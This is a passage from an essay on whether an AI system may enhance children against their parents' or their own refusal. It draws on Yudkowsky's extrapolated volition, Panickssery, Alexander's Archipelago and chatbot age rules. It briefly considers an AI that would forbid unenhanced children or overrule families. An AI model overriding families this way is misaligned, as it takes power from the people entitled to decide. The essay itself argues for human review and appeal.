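| Nobody can tell whether a better memory will suit the child | Knowledge | Weakens, though waiting may still be better | Weakens, but gives a reason to advise him, not to force him |
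| The child may not be competent to decide | Knowledge | Better tests would probably confirm it | Better tests might show that he is competent |
| Overruling a refusal does damage | Its effects on the family and child | Remains | Remains, and is greater if he is the one refusing |
| An ordinary memory isn't a serious harm | A judgment about harm | Remains while ordinary life is manageable | Remains on the same condition |
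| Parents are responsible for raising their child | Standing | Remains | Remains, but shrinks as he matures |
| People should decide about their own bodies | Standing | Her parents and others hold this right in trust | He can largely exercise it himself |
| Anyone who overrules a family must answer to somebody | Standing | Remains | Remains |

### Who is entitled to decide

Standing is the right to make a decision, and the person who would decide best doesn't automatically have it. A teacher may know that a couple have chosen the wrong school for their son, but she can't enrol him in a different one. The couple have to live with him and answer his complaints, and a court can hold them accountable if they neglect him.

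Gheaus's demand that people justify any avoidable power over a child applies to an AI system as much as to parents. Small children need somebody to have power over them, but this girl already has two parents, so the system's power over her is avoidable. A system that can overrule every parent also has more power than any of them, and she won't outgrow its authority at 18 if it also has authority over adults.

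If a legislature appointed an AI system to decide medical disputes, limited what it could order and let families appeal to human judges, the system would have roughly the authority of a court, but no more. Courts have used their power over children's treatment mainly to protect children's lives and health. Even if the system judged more accurately than a human, that wouldn't by itself give it a new power to improve healthy children.

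People who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether sleeping soundly is better than learning Greek in half the time, so a system's low error rate is a poor reason to exempt its choice between them from human review. A consequentialist could answer that appeals and elections are valuable only because the people in charge make mistakes, and that there is no point in subjecting a system that makes almost none to a human court. That reasoning works for sums, where people can check the answer.

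People would also need a way to check the system's claimed accuracy. Suppose the claim is that fewer than 1 in 100 of the six-year-olds it selects will regret the procedure at 40. To support that claim at the usual 95 percent confidence level, researchers would have to follow about 300 of these children for 34 years and find no regrets, and by then the developers would have replaced the system many times.

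Refusals help reveal mistakes about an enhancement's effects, because the children who go without it show what would have happened otherwise. The comparison is imperfect, since families who refuse probably differ from families who accept. But if an AI system enhanced every child in the same year and was wrong about the effects, all of them would suffer from the mistake, and there would be no unenhanced children of that age to reveal it. Even an AI system that cared only about well-being would therefore have a reason to honor some refusals.

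### Could refusing enhancement become child abuse?

Nina Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* rejects what she calls successionism, the view that if humans can build AI systems that are better than humans, they should be content for those systems to replace them. Her reason is that she prefers her own kind, not that only biological beings matter. She likewise wouldn't agree to have her family killed or sterilized to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

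Panickssery accepts improvement that is very gradual, where each generation comes from the last and endorses what it is becoming. She thinks she might agree to edit herself, gene by gene, into a distant descendant, if she could reflect on each step and approve it. If change needs each generation's endorsement, it has to stop, at least for a while, when parents refuse it.

One commenter attributed a worry about unenhanced children to her, though her post doesn't mention them. The commenter thought most people, after reflection, might come to see deliberately creating an unenhanced human as a form of child abuse, because the child would be more prone to suffer or have a much worse life than was possible. An AI that faithfully served humanity's considered values might then forbid it.

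The commenter gives two reasons for calling refusal abuse, and the second is more serious. The first is that the child's life will be much worse than it could have been, which is a harm only on the baseline that counts every missed advantage as an injury. The second is that the child will tend to suffer. If parents could spare their child years of severe depression at no risk and refused, many people would already say that they had failed her. But sparing her that would be close to preventing disease, and it doesn't follow that parents who decline a better memory for their child are abusers.

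Another participant in the discussion suggested that people differ in how fast they are comfortable changing. They might disagree, for example, about how much a society should subsidize people who wait for the second generation of a technology. That question is more useful to a ruler than whether refusing is abuse, because a family can't wait long if waiting makes ordinary life unmanageable.

Others in the discussion debated whether an AI that followed humanity's values would already have taken objections like Panickssery's into account. They had in mind a particular proposal for working out those values.

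### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for an extremely powerful AI. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wish they were.

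Yudkowsky would have the AI do this for all of humanity, taking account of how people would influence one another as they grew wiser, and act where the results agree. He distinguishes three ways in which an extrapolation can go wrong:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when someone might or might not want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would reject the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't.
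- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

A strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, so agreement isn't a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky also wrote that the AI should be cautious about acting on a "yes" and "listen carefully for 'no.'" Under that rule, the AI would need much more agreement to enhance children than to leave them alone. But later in the same text he reduced these rules to possible features of a good society, because building them in from the start might make a bad first design too hard to change.

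The AI would first ask what people want in place of the original design. Yudkowsky therefore left out a bill of rights. He guessed that humanity would add one, but thought that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He suggested that a person he called the Last Judge might preview the outcome and be able to switch the AI off. He also admitted that 80 percent of people might agree to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, so parents who refuse enhancement could lose their say.

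Yudkowsky thinks people should go along with a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. He calls parents and children a dangerous exception to this rule. He also argues that the AI shouldn't extrapolate each infant separately, because a six-month-old has no wish to become a human adult. An AI that followed only the infant's own volition might turn it into something else. The expectation that infants will grow up comes from genes and parents.

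He mentions the possibility that humanity will decide which states of mind are good enough to start from, and require everyone else to grow into one of them. A six-year-old would have to become 18 before choosing how to develop from there. This rule seems to favor parents who want to wait, but it could count against them if people decided that an ordinary memory wasn't good enough to start from. Elsewhere, his list of things that a future society might accept but that would shock people today includes treating six-year-olds as old enough to consent.

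Extrapolation is also hard to use for decisions about enhancement, because Yudkowsky counts thinking smarter, even with more neurons, as part of thinking faster. To find out whether the six-year-old would want a better memory, the AI would imagine a cleverer version of her, who might well have one already. That is like asking only women who have already had the procedure. Yudkowsky's notion of distance offers some protection, since the AI is supposed to give less weight to positive instructions from a self that the actual person wouldn't recognize, but this is one of the rules he demoted.

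Conitzer describes where extrapolation could lead when one party is far more intelligent than the other. In his example, humans who serve ants set up a council to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. The council decides to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop. Nobody can ask the ants whether they like this. The memory procedure is different because the girl's parents understand quite well what it would be like to forget less. Their refusal would be harder to interpret if the system offered a change people have no concept of.

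In another of Conitzer's scenarios, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and never alter it, although the ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills. A rule against enhancing children whose families refuse could also prevent some good outcomes. But a family can withdraw its refusal at any time, whereas the ants cannot tell the humans that they would like a new kind of hill.

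Yudkowsky proposed extrapolation as a goal for designers who had already solved the technical problems of building such an AI safely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation, recommends it only to people extremely confident they can align an advanced AI with complicated goals. It does not support letting a less reliable system guess what a family would want and act on the guess.

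### Would objections to enhancement already count?

One reply to the worry about unenhanced children was that extrapolating human values should resolve it. If Panickssery's essay could persuade humanity not to value enhancement, then people who knew more and had thought longer would already have been persuaded, and the AI would act accordingly. The person who replied still thought that even an aligned AI could threaten anyone with unusual values.

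Someone answered that the reply assumes too much. Power and influence might work differently inside the extrapolation than among real people, and it is reasonable to distrust the method in principle or in practice. The result might also depend on people's opinions when the extrapolation began, in which case it would be worth trying to change those opinions beforehand.

A good argument shouldn't be lost merely because few people have heard it. But parents may refuse enhancement because of what they value rather than because they have missed an argument, and an AI could extrapolate their values perfectly and still find them in the minority. Yudkowsky himself concedes that the programmers' choices will make a huge difference and that different starting points might lead to different stable results. He also says that the extrapolated result would have no moral authority, and that he wouldn't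 feel obliged to change his mind if he disagreed with it.

Another commenter pointed out that humanity's values could include letting people keep their differences. A majority who wanted enhancement for their own children might also want their neighbors to be free to refuse it. That would protect the parents if the majority saw the daughter as part of her parents' life. But if they saw her as a separate person who was missing out, tolerating her parents' refusal wouldn't settle what they should do for her.

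### Letting communities differ

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a world designed for people who can't agree. A wizard reveals a chain of unsettled islands, and any group with enough members can found a community there under its own rules. A central government, UniGov, stops communities from attacking one another, from causing harms such as pollution that spread to other islands, and from broadcasting media to communities that don't want it. An island of families who refused enhancement could exist beside one where everyone accepted it.

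Alexander recognizes that children are the difficulty, because they didn't choose their island. Besides strict laws on child-rearing, he gives UniGov two ways to protect them. Any child who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket, and UniGov will destroy a city that tries to stop her. Since a child may be too young or too frightened to know that she can leave, every child must also attend a class where a UniGov representative teaches them about the other communities and how to reach them.

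This requires less of parents than Wisconsin required of the Amish. They could teach their children whatever else they liked, and the class would not alter the children's bodies. It also suits the fifteen-year-old fairly well. He could move to a place that offered the procedure if he wanted it, or to one where nobody would force it on him if his parents tried to. Either way he would have to give up his home, which is a lot to lose for a better memory but perhaps a fair exchange for escaping an operation he has refused.

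The scheme does much less for the six-year-old. She could attend the class but not be able to judge what she heard, and few people would let her leave because she said she wanted a better memory. If the procedure works only on a young brain, she will be too old for it by the time her right to leave is useful to her.

Alexander doubts that exit rights would achieve much even for adults. Americans can move to another state or apply to live in another country, but few do so for political reasons, because their jobs, friends and families are where they already live. He offers the islands as a pure case for comparison and doesn't think they are practical, partly because there is no empty frontier.

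*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a reply to Alexander's blog post, raises the questions of who would teach the compulsory class, who would write the curriculum and who would control UniGov. People would pay taxes to a government in which they apparently had no vote. Readers defended Alexander by saying he meant the islands as a model for judging whether a policy moves toward such a world or away from it. That defense is fair, but the questions would need answers if an AI system ran UniGov. A sufficiently persuasive teacher could get a whole generation of children to leave their island while claiming only to inform them.

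A commenter under Panickssery's post thought that no arrangement of islands could resolve the conflict over children. If outsiders leave alone a strict religious community that regards leaving the faith as a catastrophe, its children may grow up under rules that make them miserable. If outsiders insist on the class, parents live in constant fear of losing a child. Giving everyone more land or money wouldn't help, because both sides care about the same children. This is a good objection to the idea that separation ends disagreement, but a weaker one to requiring the class, since a parent's fear that an informed child will leave is hardly a reason to keep her uninformed.

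### Rules for today's chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules about minors, but none concerns enhancement. These rules govern chatbots, which can at most advise a family. They are still the nearest existing practice, because they show how two large developers treat young people's choices and parents' control.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave. TechYes' *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens* lists four commitments for ChatGPT: put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage them to seek support offline, be clear about what they can expect, and treat them neither with condescension nor as adults. The last resembles Lord Fraser's idea that control over a child should shrink gradually. Putting safety first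 is closer to the courts' practice of overruling adolescents who are in danger, although a chatbot that declines to help does nothing to a teenager's body.

OpenAI has also introduced parental controls and age prediction. *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, published by OpenAI, says the controls help families guide how ChatGPT works in their homes. Parents' power to limit what a chatbot does at home is much smaller than the power to refuse a permanent change to a child.

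Anthropic sets a firmer age limit in its terms for Claude, its chatbot. Users must be at least 18, or older where local law sets a higher age of consent to such services, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. That clause doesn't offer a parent's permission as an alternative. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026) reports that since July 2026 the privacy policy has said Anthropic may ask consumers to confirm their age or identity. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that an outside company, Yoti, runs the checks and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

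Children can still encounter Claude through other organizations' products. Anthropic (2026) publishes separate guidelines for organizations that serve minors. According to ConductAtlas's summary, products open to minors must filter content for their age and comply with children's privacy laws, and Anthropic can cut off companies whose products don't.

An age check that returns only a pass or a fail treats a 15-year-old like a 6-year-old, whereas *Gillick* requires competence to be judged for each decision. That simplicity may be acceptable for a chatbot, since a child who fails the check only goes without the service. A provider of enhancement could sensibly use such a check before accepting a young person's consent, but it shouldn't require one before accepting a refusal, because being unable to prove their age doesn't change the fact that they refused.

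Laws on parental consent to online services mostly concern data. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission has advised that a school may consent in the parents' place when a company uses the information only for education. In the European Union, a company that relies on consent to process a child's data must get it from a parent if the child is under 16, though member states may lower the age to 13.

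American parents who want to keep a child away from an AI tutor at school for religious reasons could cite *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, the storybook case, but a court would have to decide whether a tutoring program burdens their faith in a similar way. Parents who object only because they think children learn better from people would find little help in *Mahmoud* or *Yoder*.
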